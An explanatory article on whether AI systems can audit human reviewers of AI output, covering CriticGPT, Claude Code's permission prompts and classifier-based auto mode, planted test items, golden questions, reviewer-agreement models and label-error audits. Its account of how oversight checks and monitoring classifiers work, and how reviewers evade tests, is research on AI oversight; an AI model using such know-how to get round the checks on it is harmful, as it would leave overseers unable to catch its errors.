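# Using AI systems to audit the quality of human oversight of AI

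## What does it mean for an AI to audit human oversight, and why would anyone want it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of checking what an AI system produces or does, and stepping in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. An audit of human oversight is a review of the overseers' past decisions to judge whether they did the job well. In a hospital, a senior doctor might do this review. In an AI audit, another AI system does it.

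One reason to want AI audits is the number of human decisions to check. The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, that can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions from a developer every day. No supervisor is going to reread them all. The other reason is that nobody has a settled way to tell whether oversight works. Gaube and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because it is hard to turn a legal demand for effective oversight into a test.

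### From output to review to audit

Companies that build chatbots pay people to rate the chatbots' answers, then train the model towards answers that earn high ratings. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if the file sits inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT writes one that tests whether the file's path starts with those characters. A rater tries it on a few files, sees it work and marks the answer "flawless". But a path into "/safedir-old" starts with the same characters, so the function opens files it should refuse. The exercise and the fault come from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, who trained a model at OpenAI, CriticGPT, to write comments on such faults. (The rater is invented.)

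In this example, ChatGPT is the *model under review*, the system whose outputs or actions a person checks. The rater is the *reviewer*, a term that also covers people who edit, approve or reject what an AI produces. If CriticGPT reads the answer the rater passed and reports the fault, it acts as an *AI auditor*, and its report is a *flag*, a warning that this review may be bad.

OpenAI did something close to this on real data. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When a critique named a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings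 only 6% of the time.

That gap supports only limited conclusions. The 24% covers just the answers that CriticGPT had already picked out, and the people who confirmed the faults had just read an argument for them. CriticGPT also judged the answers, not the raters, so its results don't explain why a rater missed a fault. The rater may have been in a hurry, not known enough to see it, or had a generous idea of what "flawless" means.

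Gaube and colleagues describe the same arrangement in a radiology department. An AI tool marks suspected bleeding on a head scan, and a radiologist decides whether to accept the mark. In an oversight layer above them, software records the diagnoses and may flag likely errors, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. An AI auditor would take over some of the senior radiologist's work.

### Where people review AI output today

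Rating answers for RLHF is only one such job. Developers approve the actions of coding agents one at a time, and they also review finished work. Anthropic reports that at Adobe, agents build and check web pages, then send engineers a "pull request", a bundle of proposed code changes, to review. In medicine, AI systems listen to consultations and draft the notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions remained hard to spot, because the clinician has to notice something missing from the page. Clinicians also check AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that nearly all the drafts in live trials needed edits before sending.

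This changes experts' work from performing a task to watching a machine perform it, and they do not always like the change. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

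### Careless, mistaken and harmful reviews

In a *careless* review, the reviewer doesn't pay real attention. For example, a developer who has clicked "approve" sixty times in an afternoon clicks it again without reading the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

In a *mistaken* review, the reviewer makes an honest effort but gets it wrong. In the CriticGPT study, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience searched ChatGPT's code for bugs that other contractors had planted. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example and could run the code and look things up, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to the difficulty of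 the bugs.

A *harmful* review causes damage through bias or bad faith. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay focused on the task), and intentions that fit the role. The three kinds of bad review fit this scheme fairly well. Mistaken reviewers lack knowledge, careless ones lack self-control or have stopped caring, and harmful ones have the wrong intentions. If a reviewer lacks the power to change anything, the fault lies with whoever designed the job, so an auditor that flagged the reviewer would be blaming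 the wrong party. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that approval prompts and pause buttons can give the appearance of supervision without the conditions for it, and leave the user to take the blame.

The distinction matters because an auditor needs different evidence for each kind. To show that a review was mistaken, the auditor needs facts about the item reviewed, such as whether the function opens files outside the directory. Those facts do not establish whether the review was careless. The developer who approves everything unread will be right nearly every time if nearly every command is safe, while a contractor who has worked honestly for fifty minutes may be wrong. An auditor that looked only at verdicts would pass the developer and flag the contractor. To detect carelessness, it needs evidence of how the reviewer worked. Detecting bad faith usually requires a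 pattern across many decisions, since a single override of one applicant might have an honest reason.

Even when a reviewer clearly misses an error, the reason can be unclear. In a 2025 simulation that epocrates summarised, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal properly with errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The misses alone could not show which doctors had skimmed the drafts and which had read them closely and been fooled.

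### Automation bias, and what an approval rate can prove

People who check machines are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is reasonable to focus elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, so the bias has little to do with stupidity or laziness. When nothing bad happens for a while, the lack of checking becomes a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable AI agent can therefore be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

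The effect can be large. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which people read mammograms alongside an AI system's suggestions. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Sánchez says this result needs confirmation because it comes from a single simulated reading exercise. The European Union's AI Act mandates human oversight of high-risk AI systems and requires their providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that by focusing on providers, the Act does too little to address design and context as causes.

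Approval rates alone are not enough to diagnose automation bias. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex. They may well do so, but if three commands in every hundred deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would have the same approval rate as one who refuses three at random. Anthropic also says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

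Its other figures are more informative. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can push back when they engage, although people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. At some point, 62% of users have switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which is fairly direct evidence that they did not want to review them. Measuring whether reviewers catch dangerous commands requires knowing which commands were dangerous, so Anthropic also inserted one into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers.

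A low acceptance rate is no more proof of careful oversight than a high one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from audit logs that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used AI-drafted replies to patients only 19.4% of the time. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so an unused draft was not necessarily read and rejected.

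### Auditing, assisting and replacing

Much of the research that seems to concern AI audits of reviewers is about something else, such as *assisting*, in which the AI comments on an item before a person makes the decision. In one part of the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues put the model's comments into the contractors' review forms before the contractors started. The contractors kept some comments, deleted others and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own critiques.

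Anthropic's auto mode, which the company began making the default in August 2026, removes most of the human's decisions. A classifier checks each action before the agent takes it, allowing the safe ones and blocking the risky ones. The human resumes reviewing actions only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) tests a similar substitution in medicine, using a model instead of a physician to grade AI answers to surgical patients' questions. Both are cases of *replacing*, so there is no human review left to audit.

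*Auditing* means examining a decision that a person has already made and judging how well they carried out the review. One model can serve in all three ways, as CriticGPT nearly did, but success in one does not imply success in another. A classifier that blocks more dangerous commands than people do is a good candidate to replace them. As an auditor, it could identify commands that a person should have refused, but it could not tell whether the person had read them.

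An audit is also less informative when the same model has already advised the reviewers. If they saw its comments before deciding, their agreement with it is weak evidence that they reviewed well, because they may have copied its answer.

### How to score an auditor

*Sensitivity* is the share of bad reviews that the auditor flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound reviews that it leaves unflagged. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. All three need a *reference standard*, the judgement we treat as correct when deciding which reviews were bad.

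Medicine has long used these measures, and a breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews shows how they fit together. In the trial, people read mammograms with AI support. For every 1,000 women, they found 6.4 cancers, and another 1.55 were found between screening rounds, so sensitivity was 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%. Specificity was 98.5%. But in the trial's interim analysis, the readers called back about 22 women in every 1,000, of whom about 6 had cancer, so precision was only a little over one in four. Cancer is rare among women at screening, so even a small error rate among the healthy majority produces more false alarms than correct ones.

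The same arithmetic applies to an auditor of reviewers. If 40 of 1,000 reviews are bad, an auditor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 32 of the bad reviews and 48 of the 960 sound ones. Its precision is 32 out of 80, or 40%, so most of its flags fall on reviewers whose work was sound.

The screening trial had a great advantage because a missed cancer may become apparent later, whatever the reader thought. Reviews of AI output seldom have such an independent check. In the "flawless" experiment, the reference standard was the judgment of another contractor, who could see CriticGPT's critique. The 24% is a kind of precision measured against that judgment. Sensitivity can't be calculated from the experiment, because the follow-up with critiques covered only answers where CriticGPT had named a problem.

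Anyone evaluating an AI auditor has to find out whether it catches bad reviews and leaves sound ones alone. They also have to work out how to check this, since the people who would have to supply the right answers are much like the people whose answers are in doubt.

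## By what signs can an AI auditor recognise a bad review?

Most reviews of AI output have no answer key, so an AI auditor needs other ways to recognise a bad one. It can judge the item for itself, study the traces the reviewer left, plant a few items with known answers, or compare reviewers with each other.

### Judging the item again

The simplest method needs only the item and the reviewer's verdict. The auditor judges the item without seeing the verdict, compares the two and flags a mismatch. If it tried the file-opening function on a path into "/safedir-old", it would find the fault and flag the "flawless" rating. This method detects mistaken reviews, provided the auditor is right. It misses any error the auditor shares with the reviewer, and it passes a careless reviewer whose verdict happens to be correct. A mismatch may also mean the item has two defensible answers.

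That last problem is severe when people choose the better of two chatbot answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who attends to a share η of the items and answers the rest at random. An expert relabels a sample, and the company counts how often the two agree. The chance of agreement on an item is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's preferences line up. The value of c is near 1 if nearly every choice is obvious to both, and near 0 if most are close calls. With c at 0.2, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 60% of the time and one who ignores a fifth of the items agrees 58% of the time, so the company needs a great many items to tell them apart.

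Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 items per rater. They point out that a company able to afford this could pay the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then have to assess the experts. An AI auditor can reread every item for much less money, but somebody still has to assess the auditor.

An auditor can show raters some items twice and check whether they give the same answer both times. This avoids having to decide whose taste is right. But it catches careless raters only if they answer at random, and many don't. For example, a developer who carelessly approves every command would pass the check because their answers are perfectly consistent.

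A mismatch alone also gives a second reviewer little to check. The auditor can add a critique that names a specific fault in the approved output and send both to that reviewer, as OpenAI did with the answers its raters had called flawless. This helps only with faults that the auditor names and people can then confirm, and a persuasive critique of a sound answer may mislead the second reviewer too.

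### Reading the reviewer's reasons and habits

When reviewers have to explain their verdicts, an auditor can check whether each explanation refers to anything in the item, whether it supports the verdict, and whether the same sentences appear under other items. If a reviewer praises a function's error handling and the function has none, the reviewer probably didn't read it. But a careful reviewer may write only "fine", and a chatbot can write a fluent justification for a verdict that a careless reviewer picked at random.

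Software can also record how long a reviewer spent on each item, what they edited and how often they approved. The auditor compares these records with what the task would plausibly require. Nobody can read a 600-word answer in five seconds, so approving one that quickly is good evidence of a careless review, even if the verdict was right.

A long review time is weaker evidence of care than a short one is of carelessness, because an item that stayed open for ten minutes may have been open while the reviewer was on a break. Reviewers can also be fast because the job requires it, as in Faas and colleagues' grading study, which had a tight time limit. Edit counts are as ambiguous as approval rates, since a good draft needs no edits. An auditor can't establish from any of these records that a verdict was correct.

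### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error placed among a reviewer's ordinary items. The auditor counts how many of these errors the reviewer catches. Anthropic did this when it slipped a dangerous command into its testers' coding sessions. A major advantage of this method is that nobody has to work out the right answers for the real items.

Airports have the most experience with testing reviewers with planted cases, though their screeners check X-rayed bags rather than AI output. In threat image projection, software superimposes a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. Airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few of the images must take extra training.

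In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied how many of these images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Their data covered about 1.2 million images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They randomly split each screener's results in half and measured how well the halves agreed. From this they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck.

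Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 images per screener in the early years. By the last half-year it took 189, because the average hit rate had risen and most screeners scored close together near the top. When a score has consequences for the individual, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 images per half-year.

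The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with actual prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored higher on the fictional threats caught more of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But hit rates were higher on the fictional images than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of the fictional threats probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones.

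#### How many are enough?

Suppose an auditor plants 20 errors in the items a reviewer checks, and the reviewer must catch at least 15 to pass. If the reviewer has the same chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. A reviewer who catches 90% of such errors in the long run will fail about 1% of the time. One who catches 60% will pass about 13% of the time.

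So a test with 20 planted errors separates good reviewers from poor ones fairly well, but it is unreliable near the pass mark. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors is above the standard but still fails about one time in five. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 75, that reviewer fails about 9% of the time, and one who catches 60% almost never passes. But the airport in the study planted threats in 2.9% of bags, and at that rate a reviewer would have to check about 3,400 items to meet 100 planted ones.

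The test also needs some items known to be sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the system did not separate them from bags that screeners had rejected for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water.

#### Golden questions

In labelling work, the equivalent of a fictional bomb is a golden question, an item with a known answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good golden question needs a near-certain answer and the same format as the ordinary items. They find candidates with a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They pick the answer pairs on which its prediction is most confident, and suggest that human experts then filter the selection.

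Choosing golden questions by the reward model's confidence takes little work, but it favours easy items, so a rater who handles the clear cases and guesses at the difficult ones can pass. Although the model's most confident tenth of predictions matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets tested, the answer key may still contain errors.

Reviewers can also adapt to the test. If a rater's effort were fixed, the test's error would shrink exponentially as golden questions were added. But a rater who wants the bonus for as little work as possible will drop to a level just above the pass mark, where the result is hardest to predict. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of failing someone who works at the intended level then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. They recommend using between a few tens and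 a hundred.

#### What if reviewers can spot them?

A reviewer who can recognise the seeded items can concentrate on those and neglect the rest, in which case the score measures how well they spot the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues tried to measure the difference this recognition makes with 90 paid raters, each of whom chose the safer of two AI answers in nine pairs. Two of the nine were seeded items, known as golden questions. For half the raters these looked like all the others, and for the other half they carried an instruction such as "please select Response 2".

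Raters who got both disguised questions right scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs, and the rest scored 81.1%. With obvious questions, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. As expected, the gap between good and bad raters was larger with disguised questions, at 11 points instead of 7, but with 45 people in each group and seven pairs each, chance could easily produce a four-point difference.

Even airports find it difficult to make fake threats in X-ray images look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fictional threat images from their own airport and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. For instance, a weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem was much worse when the threat was projected onto loose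 items in a tray than onto a bag. An AI that plants errors in code or medical notes would face the same difficulty, because its errors might have a recognisable style.

Test items that reviewers recognise can still be useful as training. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes experiments in which people marking objects in images knew which questions were tests and got feedback on them. Testing them both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality higher than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses helped further. But a company that makes its tests recognisable can no longer use them to measure how people work when they think nobody is checking.

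### Comparing reviewers with each other

When several people review the same items, their verdicts contain information about who is reliable, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for extracting this information, developed to deal with errors in patient records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes later uses of the method, including on anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth.

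The calculation starts with a guess at the true answer for each item, such as the majority verdict. It treats those guesses as correct and works out how often each reviewer gives each verdict for each kind of item. It then uses these error rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to reliable reviewers, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing much. This produces a probability for each possible answer to each item and a table of error rates for each reviewer, called a confusion matrix.

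The matrix is more useful than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of sound outputs and 97% of bad ones. If bad outputs are rare, this reviewer is right nearly all the time, but their approval is almost no evidence that an output is sound. A reviewer who was too strict would instead reject many sound outputs. The method can't establish why a reviewer has a given pattern, and it needs enough bad outputs to estimate how reviewers respond to them. It also needs more than one person to review the same output. Usually only one developer sees a given permission prompt, so there is nobody to compare them with.

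An AI auditor can fill some of that gap. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a version in which a model labels every item and counts as one more annotator in the calculation. The model has its own confusion matrix, so its labels do not automatically count as the truth.

#### The independence assumption

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that, given an item's true answer, one reviewer's error makes another reviewer's error neither more nor less likely. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of such methods, calls this the key assumption.

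Suppose reviewers Ana and Ben are each right 90% of the time, Carl is right 60% of the time, and half of all outputs are bad. Ana and Ben call an output bad, and Carl calls it sound. If their errors are independent, the odds that the output is bad are (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6), or 54 to 1, so Carl has almost certainly made a mistake. But if Ben copied Ana, his vote adds no information, and the odds fall to 6 to 1. An auditor that misses the copying will overestimate the odds ninefold and judge Carl too harshly.

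Reviewers can make the same mistake without copying each other. A confusing item may mislead all of them, or they may all have had the same bad instructions. AI judges also share errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which a method knows the exact error rate of each of three judges but still reaches the wrong label with near-certainty, because it ignores how their errors are correlated. In practice, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. Adding more AI auditors to the calculation may therefore increase confidence in the result without adding much information.

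The model also treats each annotator's behaviour as constant, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes. This is a weakness for auditing oversight because a developer might read the first ten commands and none of the next fifty, and the model would assign them one set of error rates that describes neither period. An auditor could estimate the two periods separately, but it would then have fewer items for each.

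#### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also works without an answer key. It scores a person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser devised it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) to reward honest ratings of things like products and academic papers.

Paying people for agreeing with each other fails because it can reward lying. In one example, half of all products are good. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. After a buyer has a bad experience, there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will report a good one. If she were paid for matching the next buyer's report, she would do best to lie and report a good experience.

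Miller and colleagues instead use her report to make a forecast. If she reports a bad experience, the forecast gives the next buyer a 54% chance of reporting a good one. If she reports a good experience, the chance is 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. Because her experience was bad, telling the truth gives her an average score of 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46, or −0.69. Lying gives her 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29, or −0.75. So she does better by telling the truth, even though her experience was unusual.

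This result also requires that, given the product's true quality, one buyer's experience doesn't affect another's. Honesty is a buyer's best policy only if she expects the other buyers to be honest. If everyone coordinates on some other signal, they can predict each other very well without looking at the product.

An auditor can use the same idea to find reviewers whose verdicts carry no information. A later version, correlated agreement, measures how often two reviewers agree on the same item and subtracts how often their verdicts match on different items. A reviewer who always approves or answers at random scores about zero, because their verdicts match another reviewer's about as often on different items as on the same item.

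Reviewers who rely on chatbots are harder to detect, because two people who paste their items into the same chatbot will agree closely on each item and can look like excellent reviewers. In the method proposed in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the auditor also collects a chatbot's answers, then compares reviewers only across items where the chatbot gave the same answer. Reviewers therefore get credit only for agreement that reflects information the chatbot did not supply.

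They tested this on two kinds of real human labels: judgements of whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and ratings of pairs of AI answers. They replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They scored each method by its chance of ranking a real labeller above a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

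Dawid-Skene scored 0.68 on the ratings of AI answers, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.70 and the new method scored 0.85. Their scores on the toxicity labels were much closer, at 0.85, 0.89 and 0.91 respectively. The older methods worked well when few labellers copied from GPT-4 and got worse as the copying spread. Dawid-Skene was often the better choice when all the cheating labellers were of the other two types.

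These cheats were easy to catch because the copyists copied every answer. Zhang and colleagues think that catching people who mix their own judgement with a chatbot's in cleverer ways may require checking many answers against the true ones. Their method also works best when the auditor uses the same chatbot as the cheats. It is designed for tasks where human judgement is the gold standard. If the chatbot is usually right, an attentive reviewer will mostly agree with it, add little beyond its answers, and so look like a copyist.

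Peer prediction has uses outside the audit of people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to score the answers of AI models.

### From flagged reviews to flagged reviewers

Most of these methods produce some false flags, which can outnumber the correct ones when bad reviews are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 reviews are bad, and the auditor has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 180 of the 200 bad reviews and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 180 of its 670 flags are correct, a precision of 27%.

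Finding more of the bad reviews would barely improve the auditor's precision, which would rise only to 29% even with perfect sensitivity. Raising specificity would help far more, and precision would reach one half at a specificity of about 98.2%.

Counting flags by reviewer can also help. Under the same assumptions, a typical reviewer with 2% bad reviews will collect about 7 flags in every 100 reviews, and chance will rarely push that above about 12. A reviewer who gets 30% of reviews wrong will collect about 30. Any single flag against that person might be a mistake, but the total is very hard to explain as bad luck. Smaller differences take more reviews to detect. A reviewer with 6% bad reviews collects about 10 flags per 100, which could easily be chance. Over 1,000 reviews, that reviewer collects about 101 flags, compared with 67 for a typical reviewer, and a gap that large is probably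 not chance.

This works only if the auditor's false flags are roughly random. Suppose the auditor is wrong about how a particular Python library works, and wrongly flags 30% of the sound reviews of code that uses it. A reviewer who specialises in that library and never makes a mistake will also collect about 30 flags per 100 reviews. The totals alone can't distinguish this reviewer from the one who gets 30% wrong, and a longer record only makes the case against the specialist look stronger. The same thing can happen to people who write their reasons in a second language, or who are right about something the auditor gets wrong.

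Comparing reviewers who handle the same kind of item would reveal part of the problem, since everyone who worked with that library would have a high count. If only one reviewer works with it, there is no one to compare them with, and somebody qualified has to decide who was right in a sample of the flagged reviews.

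## Can models find mistakes in human labels, and tell them from legitimate disagreement?

Several research teams have tested whether AI systems are right when they dispute a human label. In nearly all the tests, the human's task was to give each item a category or a score, so the results apply most directly to people who rate chatbot answers.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT experiment is one of the few that used a company's real training data. CriticGPT criticised answers that the first raters had labelled "flawless", and second raters confirmed a serious problem in 24% of those answers. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers labelled flawless.

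The 24% and 6% figures cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that CriticGPT made people four times as good at finding bad ratings. Suppose CriticGPT flagged problems in a quarter of the answers rated flawless. Reviewers would then have found a serious problem in 24% of that quarter, or 6% of all the answers, which is what people found without help. They would have reread only a quarter as many answers but found no more faults. If CriticGPT had flagged every answer, it would have quadrupled the number of faults found.

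Critiques may sway the raters who read them, so a fairer test would give two groups of raters the same flagged answers and show the critiques to only one group.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who compared critiques of ChatGPT's code without knowing their source found far more invented bugs and nitpicks in the models' critiques than in people's. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Their search procedure lets the user choose how to balance finding real bugs against avoiding false ones, but they do not know which balance is best for training data. In an audit, an invented bug would count against a rater who may have made no mistake.

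An auditor may partly remedy this problem by flagging selectively. In one of their results, a second model scored each critique's quality, and people found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they looked first at the answers with high-scoring critiques.

### When should an auditor flag?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, gives the figures needed to work this out. In the study, 475 online workers researched 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to users, and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The workers were chosen for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. The reference standard was the judgement of other, high-quality human raters.

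An AI rater did the same job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among the workers who had judged the same sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote's was 71.3%. When the researchers used the workers' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI rater's for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

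Jain and colleagues' figures show when a disagreement is good grounds for a flag, although they were not auditing the workers. The study reduces every verdict to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so when the AI and a reviewer disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on some group of items, the reviewer is also right in most of their disagreements, and most flags would be wrong. This would happen on the 280 uncertain sentences.

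The published figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and the majority vote about 82%, so most flags would be correct. If the two erred independently, about 72% of flags on these sentences would be correct, compared with 38% on the uncertain ones. People and models often get the same items wrong, so the real figures would differ.

An auditor that is more accurate than its reviewers overall can therefore be wrong in most of its flags on hard items. It should flag only where it is confident, and somebody has to set the confidence threshold by comparing the auditor with the reviewers on items whose correct labels are known. The threshold also goes out of date as reviewers improve. When Jain and colleagues reran the test with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. An auditor that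 kept the old threshold would have wrongly flagged more of their work.

When the auditor is unsure about an item, the item can go to a second person without flagging the first. The study also tested what to show that second person. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. Also seeing its verdict and reasoning helped workers when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. In the later round, with more practised workers, the evidence no longer helped, and workers who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those who had no help.

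### Searching whole datasets for wrong labels

When models confidently disagree with human labels, they can also reveal errors in labels that researchers have relied on for years. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, examined four datasets in which people had judged whether a short text, such as a summary or chat reply, was consistent with a source passage. They gave each item to four language models, with four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities the models assigned to each label.

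In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply was "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a 98% probability. Two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either label and agreed with the models.

The researchers sampled 160 items from each dataset. Depending on the dataset, the models disputed between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels, and the researchers judged between 6.2% and 21.2% of all the labels to be wrong. Across the four samples, the original label was wrong in about 46% of the disputes. When the models' confidence was above 95%, the label was wrong in over two-thirds of them. That is precise enough to be useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but up to a third of even the most confident flags were on sound labels.

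This study's reference standard has weaknesses. The two researchers initially agreed on only 75.7% of the items they rechecked, and reached 93.2% after discussing their differences. They rechecked an item only if the models had flagged its label, and treated every other original label as correct. As a result, the study can't show what share of all label errors the models found, and corrections could only move labels towards the models' answers. GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the corrected labels, but GPT-4 was one of the four models whose answers determined which labels the researchers rechecked.

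#### The HH-RLHF audit

A Google audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), is closer to an audit of oversight because it examined human judgements of AI output. It used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two AI answers, with 160,800 pairs in its training set. To avoid the expense of using a large model to judge every pair, the team first used a small one to look for choices that clash with people's choices in similar conversations.

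For each pair, they found the 15 most similar prompts in the dataset. The small model estimated how likely it was that a person would make the recorded choice. It then repeated the estimate after seeing one of the similar cases with its own recorded choice. The effect of that case is

log P(choice | similar case, pair) − log P(choice | pair).

The team averaged this effect over the 15 cases and compared the result with the averages for neighbouring pairs. A very low score usually means the choice looked ordinary until the model was given people's judgments of similar conversations, while a very high score usually means the choice looked implausible from the start.

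They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme scores (5.3% of the total). A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each one with the similar case that contradicted it most, and confirmed a contradiction in 41% of comparisons. In some of these, a rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Gemini found fault with 32.4% of the flagged pairs and 14.9% of pairs chosen at random.

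The flags roughly doubled the chance of finding an error but missed most errors. If the 14.9% rate holds across the dataset, about 24,000 choices are faulty, and the flags caught about 2,750 of them, or roughly one in nine.

These figures all assume that Gemini's judgments are correct, because no person rejudged the training pairs. On a separate set of test pairs, Song and colleagues had two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, repeat Gemini's work. All three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of the comparisons. Gemini had flagged 191 errors, but the other two models both confirmed only 38 of them. The models differed mainly in how strict they were, so the number of apparent errors in a dataset depends heavily on which model checks it.

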